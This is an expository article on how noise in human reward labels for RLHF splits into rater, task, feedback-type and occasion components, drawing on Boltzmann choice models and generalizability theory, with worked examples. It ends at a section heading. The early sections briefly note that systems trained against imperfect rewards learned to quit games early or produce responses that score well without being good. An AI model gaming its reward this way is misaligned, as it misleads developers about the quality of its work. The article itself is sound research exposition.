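# Separating reward-label noise into rater, task, feedback-type and occasion components

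## Reward labels and where their noise comes from

Reward learning trains AI systems on human judgements of their outputs. People judge a sample of outputs, and developers fit a statistical model that predicts those judgements. The AI system then trains on the predictions, which can cover far more outputs than any group of people could read. Each recorded judgement is called a reward label. It usually comes from a person, but a second AI system can also supply it.

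Reward labels are noisy. Two people who judge the same output often disagree, and one person who judges it twice may give different answers. Reward learning usually describes all this noise with a single number. Educational testing has long had to deal with examiners who disagree, and its methods for dividing the disagreement among its sources also apply to reward labels, with some changes.

### From judgements to a trained system

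In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, guided by a reward, which is a number that measures how well it did. The reward formula is easy to write for a board game but much less obvious for a robot that helps around the house, an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Hand-written formulas have gone wrong even in simple settings. For instance, some systems learned to leave a game early because leaving avoided a penalty. When the reward is learned from people's judgements, the designer does not have to write the formula.

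The usual procedure for language models has three steps, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. Next they show people two responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and fit a reward model to these preferences. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. Fitting adjusts it so that preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predicted preferences. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward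 model is imperfect and long training against it can produce responses that score well without being good. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model but train on the same comparisons.

Leading companies still use human labels. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to paid crowd workers.

### One prompt, three labels

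Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a prompt from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers Cyril Ramaphosa, then adds that political positions can change and that it is worth checking the latest sources. A person could label this material in several ways (the labels here are invented):

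| Feedback type | What the person does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each answer from 1 to 10 | Zuma answer 2, Ramaphosa answer 8 |
| Comparison | Picks the better answer | Ramaphosa answer |
| Demonstration | Writes the answer the model should have given | "Cyril Ramaphosa." |

Of the three labels, only the demonstration shows that this person would rather do without the caveat. A correction, in which the person edits GPT-4's answer and deletes the caveat, would have shown this too.

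Raters, the people who give the labels, differ in what they know and want. A rater who believes Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president will pick the wrong answer to a question about it, and a rater in a hurry may dislike a caveat in an answer.

An item is what a rater judges, either one response for a rating or a pair of responses for a comparison. Some items are harder to judge than others, whoever the rater is. For example, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", in which "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage. Careful raters could disagree about an item like that.

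A task is the kind of work the items come from, which here is answering factual questions. A rater who finds a caveat unnecessary in a quick factual answer might want the same caveat in medical advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a long technical introduction to the field, similarly says that people may prefer cautious answers where safety is at stake and dislike them in casual conversation.

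The feedback type is the format of the label, and changing it can reverse how a person ranks two options. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites older experiments in which people chose option A over option B but then rated B higher.

An occasion is the time when a rater gives a label. On a second occasion, the same rater judges the same item again. By then the rater may be tired, or may have just read ten much worse answers.

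The training stage is how much training the AI system had received when it produced the outputs. If an early version gives the Zuma answer, nearly every informed rater will reject it. After more training, both responses name Ramaphosa, one with the caveat and one without, and a rater whose labels looked almost error-free a month earlier has to choose on style. Her labels now look noisier, although she is working just as carefully. In their paper on *RLHF-Blender*, a software tool for collecting several types of feedback, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) say that feedback quality may depend on training progress, task and feedback type, and call for experiments to separate these effects.

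Each of these sets of conditions (all the raters, all the occasions, and so on) is a facet.

### Severity, taste and inconsistency

Take the later pair, in which the short answer is just "Cyril Ramaphosa" and the long one adds the caveat. Four invented raters score both answers on Monday and again on Friday:

| Rater | Short, Monday | Long, Monday | Short, Friday | Long, Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
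| Ana | 7 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Carla | 9 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Dev | 7 | 9 | 9 | 7 |

Ben scores every answer three points lower than Ana does, yet they agree about which answer is better. Ben's tendency to give lower scores is called severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, warn that two AI models of identical quality can get different scores simply because a harsher rater scored one of them.

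Carla and Ana are equally harsh, since both average 8, but Carla looks for different qualities in an answer, and she does so on both days. Dev agrees with Ana on Monday and with Carla on Friday. His consistency is low in the sense that his labels do not reliably follow any standard, even his own.

People call all of this noise. In *Noise*, their 2021 book on variable judgement, Daniel Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the terms level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise for what Ben, Carla and Dev do. They give the example of criminal courts, where one study found that the average sentence was seven years and that two randomly chosen judges differed by three and a half years on average. They think pattern noise, which comes from individual values and tastes, is in many cases the largest of the three.

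Whether Carla's labels count as noise is disputed. In a court, her kind of disagreement is plainly unwanted, because a sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) reserves the word "noise" for disagreement that comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, and treats disagreement rooted in raters' own beliefs as signal worth recording. The answer depends on the product the reward model is for. A chatbot that behaves the same way for everybody must either include the caveat or leave it out, so Carla's preference will be overridden if most people side with Ana. An assistant that adapts to its user needs information about preferences like Carla's.

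The remedies differ. Once someone has measured Ben's severity, adding three points to his scores removes it. Asking Dev the same question several times and averaging his answers reveals whatever preference he has. Repeating the question doesn't help with Carla, because she gives the same answer each time.

Steady disagreement like Carla's can have more than one cause. Chew and colleagues describe two raters who disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive because they have different thresholds for offensiveness. In their contrasting example, both raters consider sarcasm offensive, but one keeps failing to notice it. Ghafouri and colleagues add the case of raters who interpret the instructions differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Such raters could pass every test of consistency and still disagree,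 and clearer instructions would be the remedy.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a real counterpart to Dev in PRISM. This rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" answered with a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They conclude that the rater had no preference to report, which is plausible for a greeting.

### Crossed and nested designs

To tell a severe rater from one who happened to receive bad answers, somebody else has to judge the same answers. In a crossed design every rater judges every item. In a nested design each rater judges only their own items. The grid shows invented ratings of four responses under both designs:

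| Design | Rater | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Ana | 7 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| Crossed | Ben | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Nested | Ana | 7 | 9 | – | – | 8 |
| Nested | Ben | – | – | 3 | 5 | 4 |

In the crossed rows, Ben scores every item three points lower than Ana, and both raters score items 3 and 4 one point lower on average than items 1 and 2. In the nested rows, the gap between the two raters is four points. Three of those points come from Ben's severity and one from the weaker items, but the nested rows alone don't show this split.

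If raters receive items at random and each judges hundreds of them, differences in item quality roughly even out, so a low average points to a severe rater. But with only one rating per item, we still can't separate a response's quality from the rater's particular liking for it or from a passing slip.

Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues (2016) ran into a similar limit in *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*. They analysed ratings of 299 medical students, each rated twice by three clinical teachers. Differences connected with the teacher made up 59 percent of the variation in ratings. Because their analysis treated each student as having a separate set of teachers, they could not separate a teacher's general harshness or leniency from the teacher's opinion of a particular student.

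Many designs are partly crossed and partly nested. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* describes a standard example in which ten people all complete three tasks, but raters 1 to 4 score only the first task, raters 5 to 8 the second and raters 9 to 12 the third. Reward data have this structure when programmers judge code and doctors judge medical answers. If the medical labels are noisier, the cause could be either the medical task or the doctors rating it.

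Complete crossing requires many ratings, but partial overlap can be enough. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish studied ratings that 15 people gave to summaries of news articles for OpenAI. Many summaries had only one rater, but enough raters shared summaries or articles to put all 15 on a common scale.

### One anonymous label per item

Suppose a dataset has one comparison for each pair of answers and doesn't record who made it. The Ramaphosa pair is labeled "short answer preferred". Carla would have given that label on either day, and Dev would have given it on Friday. A person who saw no difference but had to choose might also have given it. Ben's severity doesn't affect the label, because taking three points off both answers doesn't change which one scores higher.

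Collecting more anonymous labels does not reveal why raters disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved this for comparisons, even when many people judge the same pair once each. Suppose their labels split evenly. Each person may be wavering and choose differently from one moment to the next. Half may always prefer the short answer and half the long one. Or nobody may have a preference, and they choose at random because they have to pick one. Anonymous labels show only the even split, which is the same in all three cases.

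Asking the same people again does separate some of them. Let D<sub>diff</sub> be the chance that labels from two different raters disagree, and D<sub>same</sub> the chance that two labels from one rater disagree. Saravanan and colleagues show that

D<sub>diff</sub> − D<sub>same</sub> = τ / 2,

where τ measures lasting disagreement. To compute it, count a choice of one answer as +1 and of the other as −1, find each rater's long-run average, and take the variance of those averages across raters. In the population with two fixed camps, different raters disagree half the time and no rater ever disagrees with themselves, so the gap is one half and τ is 1. If everybody is wavering, both chances are one half and τ is 0. Indifferent raters also give a τ of 0, and it takes a "no preference" button to tell them from the waverers. The result assumes that a rater's second label is a fresh judgement.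 People who remember Monday's answer and repeat it on Friday will look steadier than they are.

Few public datasets allow such checks. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tried to compare groups of raters in PRISM but found that each conversation has only one participant, so no two raters judge the same item. The person who scored the greeting 10, 50 and 100 can therefore be compared only with themselves. Jha also gave up on HelpSteer2 after finding only combined scores without rater identities, although *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that three to five people judged each pair. MultiPref is more useful because it has four separate labels for each of its 10,461 comparisons. Repeated judgments by the same rater are even scarcer. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the most widely used datasets the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

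Better records would cost money, but the medical ratings suggest how they could help. Kreiter and colleagues estimated reliability, the share of the variation in students' average scores that reflects real differences between students. With one rating from one teacher, it was 0.24. A second rating from the same teacher raised it to 0.26, while a rating from a second teacher raised it to 0.39. Reward labels may not follow the same pattern. A repeat rating from the same rater would be nearly as useful as one from a new rater if most of the noise resembles Dev's, but almost useless if most of it resembles Carla's. Developers would therefore need to measure how much each source contributes, then decide whether the results should change which labels they pay for.

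## Boltzmann models with one temperature

Reward learning usually treats a label as a noisy choice. A rater faces some options, each option has a reward, and the rater tends to pick options with higher rewards but sometimes slips. The standard formula for such choices is the Boltzmann model, borrowed from statistical physics. The probability that the rater chooses option c is

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

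where r(c) is the reward of c and the sum runs over every option c′ on offer. The shorthand is P(c) ∝ exp(β r(c)). The number β is the inverse temperature. At a high temperature β is near 0 and the rater chooses almost at random. As β grows, the rater picks the best option nearly every time. Papers on reward learning often call β the rater's "rationality".

With only two options, A and B, the formula simplifies to

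P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [r(A) − r(B)])).

When β is 1, this is the 1952 Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to fit reward models to comparisons. Suppose the long answer about South Africa's president has a reward of 2 and the short one a reward of 1. With β at 1, a rater picks the long answer with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−1</sup>), or 73 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other values of β.

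| β | Better answer ahead by 1 point | Better answer ahead by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 99% | over 99.9% |

The letter β has a second meaning in direct preference optimization, a method that skips the separate reward model. Liu and colleagues show in their statistical survey that β there is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point, not a property of the raters.

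### Many kinds of feedback as choices

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that many kinds of feedback are choices, as comparisons are, even when nobody lists the options. Their model assigns reward to a robot's whole course of behavior. To apply the formula, a designer has to specify the options the person had and the behavior each option stands for.

| Feedback | The person's options | What the chosen option stands for |
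|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviors shown | The behavior itself |
| Demonstration | Every behavior the person could have shown | The behavior itself |
| Switching the robot off | Press the button, or do nothing | Stopping here, or carrying on as planned |
| Reward or punishment | Reward, or punish | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| State of a room | Every state people could have left it in | The past actions that lead to that state |

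The last row covers feedback that nobody meant to give. If the shoes by the front door are neatly lined up, somebody arranged them, and a robot can infer that it shouldn't scatter them. When a person writes "Cyril Ramaphosa." as a demonstration for a chatbot, she has chosen it over every other answer she could have written.

This makes it possible to combine labels of different types. If the labels are independent given the reward, their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities. Jeon and colleagues let each label have its own β in that product.

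The model's weak point is the list of options, which the designer often has to guess. Suppose β is 1 and one answer is exactly one point better than each of its rivals. With one rival, the rater picks the better answer 73 percent of the time. With 99 rivals, the rater picks it less than 3 percent of the time, because the small chances of picking each rival add up. So β is not an accuracy rate, and a designer who assumes the wrong set of options will estimate the wrong β, a risk that Jeon and colleagues acknowledge.

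### Deriving β from bounded rationality

Why should the probabilities be exponential in the reward? Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people "satisfice", meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Let r<sub>max</sub> be the reward of the best option, and suppose that the rater's choices fall short of it by ε on average:

Σ P(c) r(c) = r<sub>max</sub> − ε.

Many patterns of choice satisfy this equation. Jeon and colleagues take the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(c) log P(c), which is the pattern that assumes the least beyond the average shortfall. To find it, attach a multiplier β to the equation above and a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, then set the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero:

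−log P(c) − 1 + β r(c) + λ = 0.

Solving for P(c) gives P(c) ∝ exp(β r(c)), which is the Boltzmann model. Exactly one value of β produces a given shortfall, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. When two answers are one point apart, ε is the chance of picking the worse one. A 10 percent chance corresponds to a β of about 2.2, and a 27 percent chance to a β of 1. At 50 percent, β is 0. Above 50 percent, β is negative, meaning the rater tends to pick the worse answer.

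The derivation makes the Boltzmann model a sensible default for a designer who knows only how far a rater falls short on average, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way. A rater who errs at random across all items could have the same ε as one who is always right about geography and always wrong about medicine. The maximum-entropy argument gives both raters the same model because it uses only the average.

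### Why choices alone cannot reveal β

The 73 percent in the table appears twice, once for a β of 1 with a one-point gap and once for a β of 0.5 with a two-point gap. This is true in general. Multiply every reward by some positive number k and divide β by k. For every option,

(β / k) × (k r(c)) = β r(c),

so every term in the choice rule stays the same, and so does every probability. With k = 2, doubling all the rewards and halving β changes nothing that anyone could observe. Any set of labels is exactly as likely under the one description as under the other, however many labels there are.

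A single β is therefore a convention. Developers usually set it to 1 and let the reward model's scores spread out or bunch together to match the labels.

Ratios are another matter. Rearranging the pairwise formula gives the log-odds of choosing A:

log [P / (1 − P)] = β [r(A) − r(B)].

Suppose two groups of raters judge the same pair of answers and share the same reward. The first group picks the better answer 88 percent of the time, a log-odds of 2, and the second picks it 73 percent of the time, a log-odds of 1. Each log-odds is the group's β times the unknown reward gap between the answers. Dividing the first by the second cancels the gap, so the first group's β is twice the second's. We can partly test the assumption of a shared reward, because the ratio should be the same on every pair where the answers differ in reward.

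Groups that judge different items are harder to compare. If programmers agree on 88 percent of coding pairs and doctors on 73 percent of medical pairs, the programmers may be more consistent, or the coding answers may have differed more in quality. To tell which, we would have to know that a point of reward means the same in both tasks. We can't learn this from a reward model that can rescale its medical scores independently of its coding scores. The same problem arises when comparing early and late training stages, because the outputs have changed.

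The solution is to use items whose true reward is already known, such as moves in a game with a score, so that β is the only unknown. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) uses this kind of calibration to fit a separate β to each feedback type.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) prove that, in tasks with many steps, Boltzmann choices determine the reward except for two kinds of change, neither of which affects how much better one action is than another. Both theorems assume that β is known. If it is unknown, the choices don't determine the scale of the reward either.

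### Letting β vary

Researchers have relaxed the assumption of a single β in several ways, the simplest of which is to give each rater their own. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) shows that sending every question to the rater with the highest β can be a mistake, because errors carry information about the size of the reward gap between two answers. A rater with a β of 5 picks the better answer about 99 percent of the time when the gap is one point and almost always when it is two, so her labels hardly distinguish the two cases. For a rater with a β of 1, the rate rises from 73 to 88 percent, which makes the two cases easier to tell apart.

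The standard measure of how much one comparison reveals about the gap is β² P (1 − P). For a one-point gap, it is 0.20 when β is 1, 0.42 when β is 2 and 0.17 when β is 5. For a developer who wants to know how much better one answer is, the ideal rater is thus fairly reliable but not perfect. If the developer only needs to know which answer is better, a more consistent rater is still preferable.

#### Estimating β from a rater's background

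In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) model β as a weighted sum of a rater's traits, such as age, education and experience with language models. They fix one trait's weight at 1 to set the scale, and estimate the other weights together with the reward. In simulations with known parameters, their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time.

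They then turned PRISM's scores into 42,306 comparisons. Raters aged 55 to 64 had a β 0.28 higher than the baseline age group, and raters somewhat familiar with language models had a β 0.20 higher than the baseline familiarity group. Fluent English added 0.009. All of these effects were statistically significant, but they are hard to interpret because PRISM's participants each held their own conversations, so older raters may have seen pairs with clearer differences.

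In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) found much weaker links in the same dataset. He fitted a line for each rater that converts a reward model's score into that rater's 0–100 score, then tested whether six traits predicted the lines' slopes and intercepts. After he corrected for the number of tests, only the link between gender and the intercept remained, and gender accounted for 1.8 percent of the variation. These lines are not estimates of β, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, they suggest that background is a poor substitute for knowing which rater gave which label.

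A sum of traits can also be negative. Liu and his coauthors interpret a β of zero or below as a sign that the rater is a non-expert or even adversarial. This can be unfair to a rater like Carla, who prefers the answer without the caveat. If the shared reward favors the long answer, she appears to have a negative β on that pair. Yet she would pick Ramaphosa over Zuma like any other informed rater, which requires a positive β. She is following a different reward, which no value of β can express.

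#### A β for each rater and context

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) gives each rater a separate β for each category of prompt, because a good judge of legal answers may be a poor judge of music recommendations. The method repeatedly picks the comparison and rater that together should most improve the estimated reward.

The first test used 20 simulated raters and five kinds of context, with β drawn at random between 0 and 2. After 1,000 labels, the average error in the reward parameters was 1.25 when the method chose both comparisons and raters, compared with 3.30 when both were random. Choosing only the comparisons reduced the error to 1.48, while choosing only the raters reduced it to 2.16, so most of the benefit came from choosing the comparisons. The method also remained stable when the researchers added random errors of up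 to 3 to the β values it used for selection, so it evidently didn't need accurate values.

They used PRISM again for a test on real data, sorting its participants into 14 groups and its prompts into 22 topics. The resulting reward models had to pick the best of two to four responses that people had already scored. The chosen responses averaged 69.7 out of 100 with the full method, 69.3 when only the raters were chosen, and 68.7 with random selection. These gains are small. None of the other label-selection methods was the same procedure with a single β, so the test doesn't show how much the 308 separate β values contributed.

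To fix the scale, the researchers set β to 1 on the first topic for all 14 groups. Setting it for one group would have been enough, because all the groups share one reward. Setting it for the other 13 assumes that every group is equally consistent on that topic. If they aren't, the difference distorts the estimated reward or some of the other β values.

#### A β for each suspicious response

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives every label its own β. Its running example is the Linda problem. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more likely because all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers.

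A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's chosen answer reflects a bias of this kind. The label then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k [θ − D])),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β drops to one half and k controls how sharply it drops. A label that looks unbiased has a β near 1. One that looks biased has a β near 0 and barely affects training.

For the main test, Horter and colleagues took questions designed to elicit 29 different biases and simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. A language model trained on these labels with the adjusted β answered correctly 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before any training. With a fixed β, it answered correctly about 1.7 percent of the time, and results were similarly poor for all the fixed values tried (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1). This is expected from the scale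 argument, since a reward model trained with a β of 0.1 can compensate by making its scores ten times as large.

The improvement is large, but no human rater took part, and the judge supplied the information that overturned a three-to-one majority. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge recognized over 85 percent of the time, and by at most one point for the four that it recognized less than 55 percent of the time.

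The adjusted β is also no longer part of a model of choice, because its value depends on which answer the rater picks. Suppose the correct answer is one point better than the biased one, and β would be 0.9 if the rater picked the correct answer and 0.2 if she picked the biased one. The formula then gives probabilities of 71 percent for the correct answer and 45 percent for the biased one, which add up to 116 percent. The adjusted β is better understood as a weight for how much each label counts in training.

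### Building β from type, task and progress

None of these extensions divides β among its sources. Metz and colleagues suggest a way to do so in the paper on RLHF-Blender. For simplicity, they propose to treat β as a weighted sum:

β = α<sub>type</sub> β<sub>type</sub> + α<sub>task</sub> β<sub>task</sub> + α<sub>progress</sub> β<sub>progress</sub> + …

Each term on the right represents one influence on feedback quality, and researchers can add others. "Progress" means the training stage. The α's are weights, and the simplest option is to set each to 1/K, where K is the number of influences. A training system could then update β as conditions change.

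To estimate a term, Metz and colleagues would hold one condition fixed, for instance by looking only at comparisons, and marginalize (average) over everything else, including all the tasks, stages and people. They call this "generally infeasible", particularly as the number of influences grows. For example, three feedback types, ten tasks, four training stages and 50 raters make 6,000 combinations. They instead propose calibrating repeatedly during training, by mixing in items with a known reward or showing people the same items again. Their paper reports no large user study.

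The remark about feasibility is too pessimistic if the formula is right. The formula adds the influences together, so it has only 15 free numbers (a baseline, two for the types, nine for the tasks and three for the stages), and 15 well-chosen combinations could be enough to estimate them. Observing all 120 combinations is necessary only when the influences interact, and the formula has no interaction terms.

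Another fault is that its weights and terms are not separately identified, because the labels determine only their product. A weight of 0.5 on a term of 2 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a term of 1. Fixing the weights at 1/K removes this ambiguity but leaves another, because adding a constant to every type's contribution and subtracting it from every task's doesn't change the total.

A sum can also go negative. Suppose we have measured β for three of the four combinations below, using items with a known reward (the numbers are invented):

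| | Factual questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Ratings | 1.0 | ? |

Moving from factual to medical questions lowers β by 1.2 for comparisons. If the effects of task and feedback type are added, β must also fall by 1.2 for ratings, to −0.2. The formula therefore predicts that people who rate medical answers will favor the worse one more often than not, but the measurements contain no evidence of this.

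Adding the effects to the logarithm of β cures this fault:

log β = μ + a<sub>type</sub> + b<sub>task</sub> + c<sub>progress</sub>.

Here μ is a baseline and the other terms are departures from it. These effects add on the log scale, so they multiply on the original scale. When people make comparisons, medical questions have 0.4 times the β of factual ones, so the predicted β for ratings of medical questions is 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4. β is always positive because it is an exponential.

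The logarithm also keeps the effects independent of the units of reward, which choices can't reveal. Doubling every reward subtracts log 2 from μ and leaves the other terms alone, whereas in the original sum it would halve every effect. A model of log β can't describe a rater who reliably prefers the worse answer, but that seems acceptable because someone like Carla has to be modeled with a different reward anyway.

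The logarithm does not account for interactions between feedback type and task. If the missing value turned out to be 0.8, the move to medical questions would degrade ratings less than comparisons, and neither formula would predict this. Adding a term for each combination would fix the problem, but it would require measuring the combinations that Metz and colleagues hoped to avoid measuring.

### The case for a single β

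Developers still use one β because, once they have set it to 1, they have no additional parameters to estimate and can use data that don't record who gave each label. They also don't need raters to judge the same item twice, or calibration items with a known reward.

Alternatives to a single β need far more data. Giving each of PRISM's 1,500 participants a separate β for each of 22 topics would mean estimating 33,000 values from 42,306 comparisons. With little more than one comparison per value, the estimates would be mostly noise. Liu, Shi and Sun estimated fewer values by grouping people, but this assumes that everyone in a group is equally consistent.

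Raj measured the tradeoff for PRISM's ratings, using the lines that convert a reward model's score into each rater's own. He compared a single line for all 1,394 raters with a separate line for each. On ratings held back for testing, the separate lines reduced the typical error by 7.0 percent, even though some were based on very few ratings. He then pulled each rater's line toward the average, with a stronger pull for raters whose data were less informative, which raised the reduction to 8.6 percent. This method requires stable rater identifiers but no repeated labels, so a developer who has recorded who gave each rating can get some benefit from individual estimates without collecting new data.

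These corrections don't change predictions of which of two answers a rater will prefer. A line with a positive slope never changes which answer has the higher score, and neither does multiplying a fixed set of rewards by a positive β. In Raj's test, both the single line and the adjusted individual lines picked the preferred answer 68.3 percent of the time. The individual lines did give better probabilities, improving the loss that developers use to train reward models on comparisons by 5.7 percent. Most of that gain came from a minority of raters, and the change for the typical pair was close to zero.

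## How generalizability theory splits variance among facets

Educational testing once had its own equivalent of the single β in classical test theory, which treats a pupil's mark as a true score plus one error term, X = T + E. E includes every source of error, from a harsh examiner to an unlucky choice of question. Generalizability theory replaces E with a separate term for each source and estimates how large each one is. Lee Cronbach and two colleagues published the first article on it in 1963, and *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* gave a full treatment in 1972. Recent work mostly relies on Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook.

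### Objects, universes and universe scores

The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, the thing whose differences the scores should reveal. In a school this is the pupil, but in reward data it is the response, because the reward model has to learn which responses are better. Chew and colleagues make the same switch when they adapt measurement theory to labeling, assigning the true score to the thing labeled rather than the person who labels it. Raters and occasions are then facets.

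The choice of the object of measurement determines what counts as error. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied leaderboards for AI agents, each of which combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools. Rankings of complete agents had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, depending on the benchmark, while rankings of the underlying models from the same data had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84. If a model works well with only one scaffold, that is useful information for a customer buying the combination but error for somebody comparing models. Similarly, whether Carla's dislike of caveats is error or signal depends on the product.

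The analyst also has to decide which ratings would have been acceptable substitutes for the ones collected, a set the theory calls the universe of admissible observations. Brennan's (1992) teaching module, *Generalizability Theory*, gives the example of one investigator who accepts only college instructors with a PhD in English as essay raters and another who accepts high school teachers. Both choices are legitimate, but a variance estimated for the instructors may not hold for the teachers. Likewise, a company that estimates how much its trained contractors differ in severity learns little about how much its users differ.

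A response's universe score is the average it would get from all admissible raters on all admissible occasions. We can't observe this average, so we estimate it from the scores we have and ask how far off the estimate is likely to be. A response can have a high universe score and still be false. If most admissible raters believed that Jacob Zuma was still South Africa's president, a response naming him would have a higher universe score than the correct one, and perfectly reliable labels would train the reward model to prefer it.

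### Responses and raters

Suppose every rater scores every response once. Write i for the response and r for the rater. The score is

X<sub>ir</sub> = μ + ν<sub>i</sub> + ν<sub>r</sub> + ν<sub>ir,e</sub>.

Here μ is the average over all responses and raters, and ν<sub>i</sub> says how far the response's universe score lies above or below it. The rater's leniency is ν<sub>r</sub>, which is negative for a severe rater like Ben. The residual ν<sub>ir,e</sub> is whatever remains, including this rater's particular liking for this response and any slip (the e stands for error). The model treats the terms as uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

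σ²(X) = σ²(i) + σ²(r) + σ²(ir,e).

These three variances are the variance components. We can estimate them by hand from six invented scores:

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 7.00 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Average | 5.33 | 4.00 | 4.67 |

The model splits each score into four parts. Rater 1 gave response A an 8, which is the overall average of 4.67, plus 2.33 because A is a good response, plus 0.67 because rater 1 is lenient, plus a residual of 0.33.

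We then square each kind of deviation, add the squares over all six scores, and divide by the degrees of freedom, the number of deviations that are free to vary. The result is a mean square.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 2 × (2.33² + 0.33² + 2.67²) = 25.33 | 2 | 12.67 |
| Rater | 3 × (0.67² + 0.67²) = 2.67 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Residual | 1.33 | 2 | 0.67 |

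A mean square is not yet a variance component. Even if A, B and C were equally good, their averages would differ a little because each contains two residuals. In NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, slides from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, the long-run average of each mean square shows how much to subtract. With n<sub>i</sub> responses and n<sub>r</sub> raters,

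- MS(i) averages σ²(ir,e) + n<sub>r</sub> σ²(i),
- MS(r) averages σ²(ir,e) + n<sub>i</sub> σ²(r),
- MS(ir,e) averages σ²(ir,e).

Substituting the observed mean squares for the averages gives a residual component of 0.67. The response component is (12.67 − 0.67) / 2 = 6.00, and the rater component is (2.67 − 0.67) / 3 = 0.67. In these data, differences between the responses make up 82 percent of the variance of a single score.

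### Relative and absolute error

How much the rater component matters depends on what the developer does with the scores. If rater 1 scores all three responses, that rater's leniency raises all three scores equally and leaves the ranking alone. Only the residual can put the responses in the wrong order. This is relative error, δ, and when each response's score is an average over n<sub>r</sub> raters its variance is

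σ²(δ) = σ²(ir,e) / n<sub>r</sub>.

Now suppose that the developer keeps every response that scores at least 7 and uses these as examples for the language model to imitate. A lenient rater will let weaker responses through. The relevant quantity is absolute error, Δ, the full distance between a response's observed score and its universe score:

σ²(Δ) = [σ²(r) + σ²(ir,e)] / n<sub>r</sub>.

Each kind of error has its own reliability coefficient. The generalizability coefficient is for rankings, and the index of dependability, Φ, is for the scores themselves:

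Eρ² = σ²(i) / [σ²(i) + σ²(δ)]

Φ = σ²(i) / [σ²(i) + σ²(Δ)]

With one rater, Eρ² is 6.00 / 6.67 = 0.90 and Φ is 6.00 / 7.33 = 0.82. The gap widens when the facet's levels differ greatly from one another. *Generalizability Theory in R* (Huebner and Lucht, 2019) uses made-up test data in which questions differ greatly in difficulty, and a single question gives an Eρ² of 0.60 and a Φ of 0.26.

Reward models trained on comparisons depend only on differences between scores, but Eρ² is the right coefficient for them only when the same raters scored the responses being compared. If rater 1 scores A and rater 2 scores B, the difference between the scores includes the difference in the raters' severity. Relative error therefore equals absolute error in a nested design, where each response has its own rater. With one rater per response in that design, our example has a reliability of 0.82 for rankings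 too.

### Random and fixed facets

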